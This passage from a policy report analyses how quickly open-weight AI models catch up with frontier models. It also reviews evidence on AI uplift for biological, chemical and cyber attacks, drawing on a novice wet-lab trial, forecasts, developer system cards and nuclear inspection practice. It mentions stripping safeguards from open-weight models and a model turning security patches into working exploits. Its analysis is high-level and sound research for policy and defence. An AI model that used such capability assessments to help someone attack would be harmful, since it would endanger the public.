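The two lower rows leave out cheaper hardware. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, or rose 1.4-fold a year. Combined with the nine-month halving, this would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, from $1,000 to about $6 over four years. The classifier actually cost $5, so the dollar and calculation estimates broadly agree for image recognition.

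Open-weight language models have caught up faster than that rate would suggest. In the model list that accompanies Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and used about one-eleventh of the computing power. At 3.6-fold a year, an 11-fold reduction would take almost two years. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's computing power speculative, but even a large error would not fully explain the faster pace. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be part of the explanation.

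The price of using a model can fall even more abruptly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both always solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and the Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

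The price fell by a factor of 2.5 in one pair and 45 in the other. Neither drop is a good basis for a yearly trend, because the sellers set their own prices and may accept very different profits. But both show that the price an attacker would pay can fall steeply within months of a capability's first appearance.

### The measured lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points.

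The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the method changed. The earlier estimate averaged the delay across levels of capability, so a long wait for one level had little effect on the result. For each date, the later estimate measures how far back one must go to find a closed frontier that was not clearly better than the best open-weight model on that date. It makes a generous allowance for noise in the scores, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled sets of results. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

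The actual lag may be longer than six months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and that developers of closed models do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers may run open-weight models through outside hosting services that degrade them, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

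GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI had built itself. CAISI put its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2.

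The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the model matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months old, on a different public index. But the best closed model on that index was already nine points ahead.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, and about as well on the 32-step attack as one released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns against applying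 the result to other capabilities.

Most other cyber estimates fall in the same range. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with the four-month-old Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a 5.7-month estimate from Lyptus Research. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the next model in the series. The gap may have stopped narrowing, though Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

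A jump at the frontier could easily reopen the gap. AISI measured some of its largest recorded gains in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will replicate them. In a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

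### What happens to the lag when progress speeds up

The following example is the author's arithmetic. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. A four-month lag is then a gap of 5 points. If the pace doubles to 30 points a year, there are two simple possibilities:

- **The lag holds in time.** Open-weight models are still four months behind, but four months is now worth 10 points.
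- **The gap holds in points.** Open-weight models are still 5 points behind, but the frontier covers 5 points in two months, so the lag halves.

The four-month lag implies a gap of 5 points, less than the 8 that Epoch AI measured, because the four-month estimate allows generously for noise. The stricter estimate of six months implies 7.5 points, almost the measured gap.

Epoch AI's data allow a rough test. Its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by Epoch AI's count the open-weight DeepSeek-V2 matched it about 14 months later. At the earlier rate, the index would rise about 9 points in 14 months. The gap in actual scores is similar, since the open-weight Yi-34B, from November 2023, scores 117.4, which is 8.6 points below GPT-4's 126.

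| | Pace (points a year) | Lag (months) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's level, 2023–24 | About 8 | About 14 | About 9 |
| Prediction for 2026 if the lag had held in time | About 15 | 14 | 17 to 18 |
| Prediction for 2026 if the gap had held in points | About 15 | 7 to 8 | About 9 |
| Measured, January to May 2026 | About 15 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | 8 |

The constant gap in points fits much better. Another LessWrong analysis, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, supports the same conclusion with a different test. Open-weight developers took more than a year to replicate GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, a capable open-weight counterpart to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came only four months after it, though R1 did not catch up completely.

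This comparison covers only one famous model and one five-month period. The gap varied in between, and it briefly closed in mid-2024, when Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B on a par with the best closed model. Chinese companies also released many more strong open-weight models after 2023, which would have shortened the lag however fast the frontier was moving.

The pattern has a plausible explanation, though it may not last. Suppose that performance rises by a fixed number of points each time a developer multiplies its effective computing power by a fixed factor. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget then stays the same number of points behind, however good the algorithms become, as long as both companies have the same ones. If those shared algorithms improve faster, the follower gains those points sooner and its lag in time shrinks.

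If the leader speeds up because of methods it keeps to itself, the follower gains nothing from them, and the gap in points grows. The extreme case is a company whose unreleased AI does its research. The 2024 acceleration came largely from reasoning models, which others soon copied, so it is a poor guide to rapid progress that depends on private automated research.

### Which path gives more warning

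The case for slow progress is that it gives defenders more time to study a new capability, and governments more time to pass laws, before the capability spreads. If open-weight models stay 5 points behind the frontier and the frontier rises by 5 points a year, they lag by a year.

But slow progress also lets more people reach the frontier. As returns diminish, extra money buys the leaders less, while everyone else's costs keep falling. Pilz and colleagues conclude that a ceiling on performance distributes capabilities evenly and slowly erodes the leaders' advantage. Defenders may therefore have the long warning early in a slowdown but lose it later, when dozens of companies, and eventually individuals, have roughly the same AI. If that AI can seriously help an attacker, defenders can no longer count on having a better one, though they could still run many more copies because they have more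 computing power.

On the rapid path, a few companies, and any governments they work with, may first pull far ahead. For a while, this makes oversight simpler, because inspectors have fewer places to visit, and gives defenders much stronger tools than attackers have. The danger is that the lead could end suddenly. If a thief or an open-weight developer makes the best model available when the gap is 5 points, everyone else gains four months' worth of progress at the present pace, but if the gap is 30 points, they gain more than the whole advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at once.

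Even without a sudden leak, faster progress would make each open-weight release a bigger jump in capability. A developer that catches up every four months would add 5 points with each release at the present pace and 10 at double the pace. At the faster pace, two or three dangerous capabilities could arrive together.

Which danger matters more depends largely on whether AI can already give an attacker serious help, because slow progress offers little protection once it can.

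### Using the lag to adapt

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should treat the lag before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Leading models show what malicious people will soon be able to do, and society has until then to prepare.

She starts by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A government has a frontier target if it wants to know who is closest to building the most powerful AI. It can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters, and chip export rules may help. Stopping a novice from hacking a power grid is a fixed-capability target. AI that can help the novice gets cheaper every year, so the government would have to watch more and more people.

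Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first track a few large facilities, but eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would be a suspect, because soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, the amount needed has not fallen this way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* argues that nuclear controls have been enormously costly but at least partly enforceable, because weapons depend on a scarce physical material. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that people can copy.

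Toner therefore opposes indefinite efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, which she thinks would be ineffective and oppressive. She does support two ways of lengthening the buffer. Companies can delay the spread, for example by keeping new frontier models private for months or years, and researchers can get better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming.

Forecasting could give defenders more time than the lag between the first developers and open-weight models does. Suppose a reliable warning sign appears when the frontier is 15 points below a dangerous level. At 15 points a year, defenders have a year before any company reaches that level and another four months before an open-weight model does, so the lag provides only a quarter of the 16 months. At 30 points a year, they have six months plus a lag of two to four, which cuts the total to between eight and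 ten months. These figures are also this report's own calculations.

Toner's examples of how to use the time include helping the operators of essential services improve their cybersecurity, building new AI tools into widely used defensive software, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as illustrations. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the general aim of adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. It describes adaptation as a complement to controls that becomes more important as the number of developers grows and controls get harder.

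A common objection is that defenders will always have better AI and can use it to block attacks that rely on weaker models. Toner accepts this as part of the answer, but Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have the advantage even when defenders have better models.

Defences also take time to reach the people they protect. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The fixes therefore helped attackers target anyone who had not yet installed them. An adaptation buffer has to be long enough for people to put a defence in place, which usually takes longer than inventing one.

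Toner does not claim that the strategy will be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". The buffer for AI that can help novices create known pathogens may already have run out. When she wrote the essay, she judged that such AI was clearly on its way and that the time to prepare had begun. Well over seven months have passed since then, and open-weight models typically take four to seven months to catch up in general ability or hacking, although they may not catch up as fast in biology.

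## Biological and chemical weapons: advice, hands-on skill and automated laboratories

The shorter time to prepare matters less if AI advice does not help people get results in the laboratory. A group that wants a biological or chemical weapon faces five broad obstacles: knowledge, hands-on skill, materials, production and delivery. AI models now answer many biology questions better than specialists, so knowledge is already a much weaker obstacle. Researchers disagree about how much AI helps with hands-on skill, which explains much of the gap between alarming and reassuring estimates.

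### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed at biology

Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult whose members included university-trained scientists, worked on both biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. In March 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Its biological programme failed, although Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive known outside a government.

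Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the cult for the think tank CNAS. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, his team interviewed key members, some of them on death row. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explained the two outcomes by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained person making a chemical agent works with familiar substances and can follow a recipe. Even so, the study's second edition, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), describes the cult's difficulties with both kinds of agent.

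If Danzig is right, AI advice makes less difference for chemical weapons than for biological ones. A trained chemist's main obstacles are getting controlled ingredients, producing an agent safely in quantity and delivering it, and a chatbot can do little to help with any of these.

Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that an experienced scientist at an American army laboratory sent the letters, though some researchers doubt it. Both cases fit the idea that skill matters more than money, but two cases are too few to establish it.

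Bleek also finds that repeated failure did not deter the cult. A group that keeps trying may eventually learn what it lacks, and AI that speeds up each round of learning would help such a group more than someone who gives up after a month.

The sarin attack also led senior politicians and political scientists to predict that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No attack on that scale came in that period. These forecasts were too alarmist, but they concerned a time when an isolated group had no expert to ask.

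### The tacit-knowledge school and its critics

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University extends the lesson to governments in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. A roundtable on the book by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, summarised its main argument as being that turning a disease agent into a weapon has been far harder than people generally think, for states as well as small groups. She attributes the difficulty partly to how a programme organises its work and partly to its political and organisational setting.

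Written procedures leave out skills such as judging whether a sample looks healthy. Scientists mostly learn these by working beside people who already have them. A secret group is small and cut off from other laboratories, so its members have few people to learn from. If the group also keeps its teams apart for security, those teams cannot learn from each other.

Ouagrham-Gormley does not think AI removes this barrier. According to a summary of her view by George Mason University (2024), new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that a weapon programme must combine many stages of work and keep an organisation running for years. An assessment that tests only whether AI knows the science would therefore overstate the threat. The article recommends making it harder for groups to acquire expertise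 and combine the stages, instead of regulating each new technology by default.

Critics reply that an AI model, unlike a manual, can answer follow-up questions, look at a photograph and suggest why an experiment went wrong. Safety experts have long regarded this kind of troubleshooting as a major bottleneck for terrorists. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, told TIME that the expertise needed to start a pandemic could become accessible "to many, many more people". Critics can also argue that knowledge stops being fully tacit once someone can put it into words or show it on video.

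The two sides disagree about how many laboratory failures come from problems a novice could describe to an adviser. Until recently, nobody had tested this on more than about ten people.

### What happened when novices had AI in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet without AI (76 people) or the internet and the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off (77 people). Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use AI.

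The experiment ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had five tasks that together model building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no procedures, had to choose their own materials from a stock list, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

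Before the trial began, the researchers chose their main measure, which was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

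The difference on the main measure amounts to one person, which is too small to show either a benefit or a harm from AI. Cell growing is the only task with a hint of a real effect. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in favour of AI at least as large as the one observed about 6% of the time. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimate that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The estimated probability of some benefit is about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the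 main result.

The AI group's advantage was clearer in the intermediate steps. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. That task required exact genetic sequences and the right materials, and the models often got them wrong. The AI group therefore asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

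Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to the models.

These results partly support both schools. Demonstration taught hand technique better than text did, as the tacit-knowledge school would expect. But more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a skill that experts had thought required a mentor. A patient beginner can learn at least some of what scientists call tacit knowledge from internet videos.

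### What the trial can say about 2026 models

The trial provides little direct evidence about the strongest AI of 2026. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, so most of their work relied on models such as OpenAI's o3, which scores about 15 points below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index. Newer models might help most with tasks like the DNA one, because wrong sequences are errors of information that better software can fix without lab work. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology already make fewer of these errors. They also warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

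The trial may be a better guide to open-weight models, because one of them, Kimi K2.5, has about the same general ability as the best models in the trial. If general ability predicts ability in biology reasonably well, which nobody has shown, a few companies no longer control access to the help that the trial measured.

Some features of the design make the danger look smaller than it is. Eight weeks is short for a determined group, and beginners are bad at getting the best out of AI. The trial was also too small to reliably detect moderate effects. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

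Other features of the experiment make the danger look larger. The participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or hide anything. They worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified, and never had to combine them into one process. Combining stages is one of the difficulties that *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* says assessments often underestimate.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people who had not seen the results to predict them. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it, far above the actual results. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. With groups this small, the ranking could be partly luck, but the virologists may also have forgotten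 how hard the skills were to learn.

Parry and colleagues then showed the forecasters the results and asked them to predict the results of a repeat trial. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These new forecasts may be too low, because AI has advanced much faster on written tests than most of the forecasters expected.

### The same generation of AI at a computer

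In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied novices working only on computers. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had science degrees or training and could program, each worked on longer problems either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

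Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert results were available for four of the eight tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts had used the internet without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the time limit may have made the novices look better by comparison.

The AI models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, apparently because the novices overruled good answers or did not know what to ask. If so, some of the potential uplift in both studies has not yet been realized, and it could appear without further improvement in the models if people learn to use them better or AI agents come to need less direction. Slow progress would then offer less protection.

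The studies used much the same generation of models, yet the estimated benefit was about fourfold for computer-based work and 1.4-fold for laboratory work. The measures differ, so the ratio between these figures means little, but the gap is still large enough to matter. It is consistent with AI having mostly removed the knowledge obstacle and left the skill obstacle in place. Zhang and colleagues' result has its own weaknesses, because participants knew whether they had AI and a few found some test questions online.

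These results mean that policymakers can't reliably judge how dangerous a model is from its score on a written test. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best model on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for practical help with laboratory problems, outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. But models of that generation had little effect on whether novices in Hong and colleagues' trial finished the work.

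### What developers found in 2026

AI companies test their own models for this danger before release. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had reached its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

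These statements are compatible, because a model may save an expert team a great deal of work without giving it the ability to create something new. The last statement also concerns well-resourced teams, while the laboratory trial tested novices. A well-resourced team already has equipment and trained staff, so it can recognise a wrong answer and act on a right one. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but lacked some of the expertise it needed, and novice trials cannot show how much AI would help a group like that.

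Company judgements are informed but hard for outsiders to check. A company chooses a model's safeguards partly by judging whether the model has reached a capability threshold, so a cautious company may say a model has reached one before it has proof. Earlier trials inside Anthropic found that AI helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. But Zhang and colleagues point out that uplift studies before theirs were often small, with eight to ten participants.

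Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. If open-weight developers caught up as fast in biology as in general ability and hacking, a model as helpful as Mythos 5 is without safeguards could be available to download between October 2026 and January 2027. They may take longer, particularly if they leave dangerous material out of the training data.

Besides language models, biology uses specialised AI models that predict or design biological molecules. These matter more for new agents than for known ones. University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* summarises a report by the US National Academies, which found that current or near-term tools could help design molecules, including toxins, but could not modify a known disease agent or create a new one. The data to train tools for those tasks did not seem to exist. The National Academies also concluded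 that even advanced tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical product.

More recently, Teran (2026) reported in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* "steady, incremental progress" in AI tools for biology in spring 2026, and added that AI coding agents now make computational biology easier to enter. In biology, unlike in programming, AI progress still looks close to the slow path. One reason may be that a laboratory result takes days to check, while a computer can check a program in seconds.

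### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

No trial can measure the chance of an attack, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran between December 2024 and February 2025. It included 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Participants estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for 13 hypothetical advances in AI.

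| Assumption | Median specialist's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030, but SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the specialists' answers would then imply a risk of 1.5%.

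A later survey suggests that forecasters do not treat it that way. Months after o3's result, the 77 people whom Parry and colleagues questioned about the laboratory trial also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. The panels and questions differed somewhat, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people associate a test score with a large danger while it is hypothetical and a smaller one after AI has reached it and nothing has happened.

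After the forecasters learned that AI had not helped novices finish, their median risk estimate fell to 0.2%. When they imagined a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, it rose to 0.7%. They treat laboratory skill as relevant but far from decisive, since a fivefold rise in success only roughly doubles the estimated risk. This is presumably because an attacker would still have to want to kill, obtain materials, and produce and deliver the weapon.

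All these figures include accidents, such as laboratory escapes, so they are not estimates of terrorism alone. They are also very uncertain. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the risk from lone attackers. In its model, if AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the death estimate depends heavily on the assumed severity of an epidemic. GovAI's web summary of the same work gives a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6%.

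A rough estimate from the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that AI from mid-2025 would fall just short of that ten-point condition, even at the top of the range. The upper limit of their model's estimate for the three core tasks is 2.35 times the success rate without AI. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so this would raise it to about 15.5%, a gain of about nine points. The tasks in the trial were also easier than making a dangerous virus.

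None of these surveys directly varied the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* describes a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks change if AI advances faster or slower than expected. AI forecasters do not tire and are nearly as accurate as superforecasters on one standard test, but they rely on the same short record of attacks as other forecasters.

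### Laboratories that need fewer hands

If lack of hands-on skill is the remaining obstacle, the biggest change would come from machines that make that skill unnecessary. In an automated laboratory, robots move liquids, operate instruments and record results. Some laboratories also accept instructions from customers over the internet, carry them out with their own machines and staff, and send back the data.

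Biological research usually repeats a cycle of designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result. AI can write instructions and helps with designing and learning, while an automated laboratory does much of the building and testing. Together they could in principle run the whole cycle.

So far, AI has done only parts of laboratory research. *Risks of AI scientists* describes AI agents in chemistry and biology that design experiments, control laboratory equipment and automate routine tasks. Two early examples are ChemCrow and Coscientist. The agents have particular skills, such as choosing the right analytical tool, but do not match the overall ability of human scientists. By August 2026, *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) listed autonomous laboratories among the subjects of biosecurity policy. That shows rising concern,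 but it does not show that such laboratories can do the work of a weapon programme.

Laboratory robots have an easier job than humanoid robots in factories and homes, because they repeat a few motions in a space that engineers have prepared. They can also make up for mistakes by repeating a whole procedure. With 98% success at each step, a 50-step job runs without an error only 36% of the time, but three independent attempts give about a 74% chance of at least one clean run. People still have to prepare materials, clean and repair the machines, and notice when something unexpected has happened, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in these tasks.

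Automation would make laboratory skill easier to copy. A skilled person can train only a few others, and slowly, but a procedure that works on one machine can be copied to an identical machine in seconds. Each step that a machine takes over from a person turns tacit knowledge into a file, which can leak just as the trained parameters of an AI model can. Anyone who obtained the file would still have to build, buy or rent the machine.

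Automated laboratories are expensive and complex, so a private individual would mostly have to be a customer of someone else's, while universities, drug companies and governments can own them and employ engineers to run them. The provider can check who the customer is, read the instructions and refuse the work. A group that builds its own secret laboratory avoids these checks. Remote laboratories could therefore give a novice more skill but less secrecy, if providers review what customers ask for.

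States do not have to get past a provider's checks. For a government with a secret programme, automation would mainly reduce the number of people who might talk, defect or make mistakes. Ouagrham-Gormley's argument implies that it would also reduce the need for scientists to learn from one another, which secrecy makes difficult. Automated laboratories may therefore help governments with weapon programmes well before they help terrorists.

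There is little direct evidence on novices using automated laboratories. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues gave their participants one, and Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not hold for AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. A trial that gave novices an automated laboratory would be more informative than another test of advice alone.

### Which obstacles weaken first

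Speed changes the order in which the obstacles give way and, even more, the time between one and the next.

| Obstacle | Slow path | Rapid path | Software ahead of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Weak already for known agents; the help spreads to almost everyone | Weakens further, and new agents may come within reach of expert teams | As on the rapid path |
| Hands-on skill | Weakens over years as people learn to use AI advice | Weakens soon after knowledge, once machines can do varied bench work | Remains the main limit for novices, but matters less to trained people |
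| Materials | Hold, and governments have time to tighten controls | Hold only as well as the controls already in place | Hold, and matter more |
| Production | Changes little | Weakens with robotics, first for states and large companies | Weakens mainly where automated laboratories already exist |
| Delivery | Changes little | Planning weakens first, the physical part with robotics | Planning weakens, the physical part does not |

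On the slow path, lack of knowledge is mostly no longer an obstacle, and lack of hands-on skill becomes less of one only gradually. If the forecast of 11% success by 2030 is about right, novices' success rate would rise by only about four percentage points in the four years after 2026. The danger would then come mainly from the number of people who might try, because open-weight models would give very many people the same advice, and even a small chance of success adds up over enough attempts. But few people want to cause an epidemic, so attacks would not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of people able to carry them out.

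On the rapid path, the obstacles of knowledge, skill and production could all weaken within a year or two of one another. Because an attacker must overcome all three, the risk would stay low while any one remained and rise steeply once the last was overcome, so a calm period would be poor evidence of safety. Luhachack and colleagues discuss an "if–then" approach from the National Academies, in which observers watch for early signs of specific new capabilities. This approach would work on the rapid path only if governments had agreed on their responses beforehand. AI would also speed up vaccine design and early warning, but factories would still have to make the vaccines and health services would have to deliver them.

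If software advances much faster than robotics, the scenario closest to autumn 2026, people who already have some laboratory training benefit first. They can turn good advice into results, and they far outnumber weapons specialists. A complete beginner still lacks the skill, and even a rich group still needs materials and a way to deliver the weapon. Better advice would then make automated laboratories more valuable to an attacker, because their machines could supply the skill that robots elsewhere still lack. The companies that run these laboratories would be among the few able to notice and stop a weapon programme that had everything else it needed.

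## Nuclear weapons: materials, concealment and detection

Automated laboratories might one day supply much of the skill that a biological weapon requires. Nuclear weapons have a different bottleneck, because they all need fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium straight from a mine cannot, so a state must either enrich it, usually in large numbers of fast-spinning centrifuges, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. Both routes require plants that are expensive, hard to run and hard to hide.

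### Why only nine states have the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and more have the industry to build them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that secret programmes have rarely gone unnoticed since the Cold War because fissile material is difficult to get and the plants that make it are conspicuous. Enrichment and plutonium separation either release detectable traces or need large buildings. A state can turn the finished material into a weapon in small laboratories, where outsiders are unlikely to notice, so inspectors concentrate on the material.

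A government also needs a reason to want a nuclear weapon, and technology that makes one easier to build does not provide that reason. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Montgomery notes that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany never went beyond exploring the idea of building one, and that Brazil and Argentina went only a little further. None of them seems to have had a clear reason to continue.

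A terrorist group could hardly build and run an enrichment plant unnoticed. It would have to steal fissile material or get it from a state, and there is no public evidence that any group has obtained enough for a weapon. AI advice therefore helps a group seeking a nuclear weapon less than it helps one seeking a biological weapon.

### What inspectors look for

Almost every state has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors check whether a state's records match the material they find. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly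 3,000 inspections, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images for 2025. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field at some 1,400 facilities, about ten days each.

These methods work best at sites that a state has declared. Iraq ran a large secret programme that inspectors mostly missed until 1991. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but states choose whether to accept it. The IAEA reports that 137 states had both a full inspection agreement and the protocol in 2024, but it could conclude for only 75 of them that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could vouch only for the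 material they had declared. A 2026 statement by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, also gave the figure of 75, with 63 evaluations still open. Inspectors cannot yet rule out hidden sites in states with open evaluations, though an open evaluation is not a sign of cheating.

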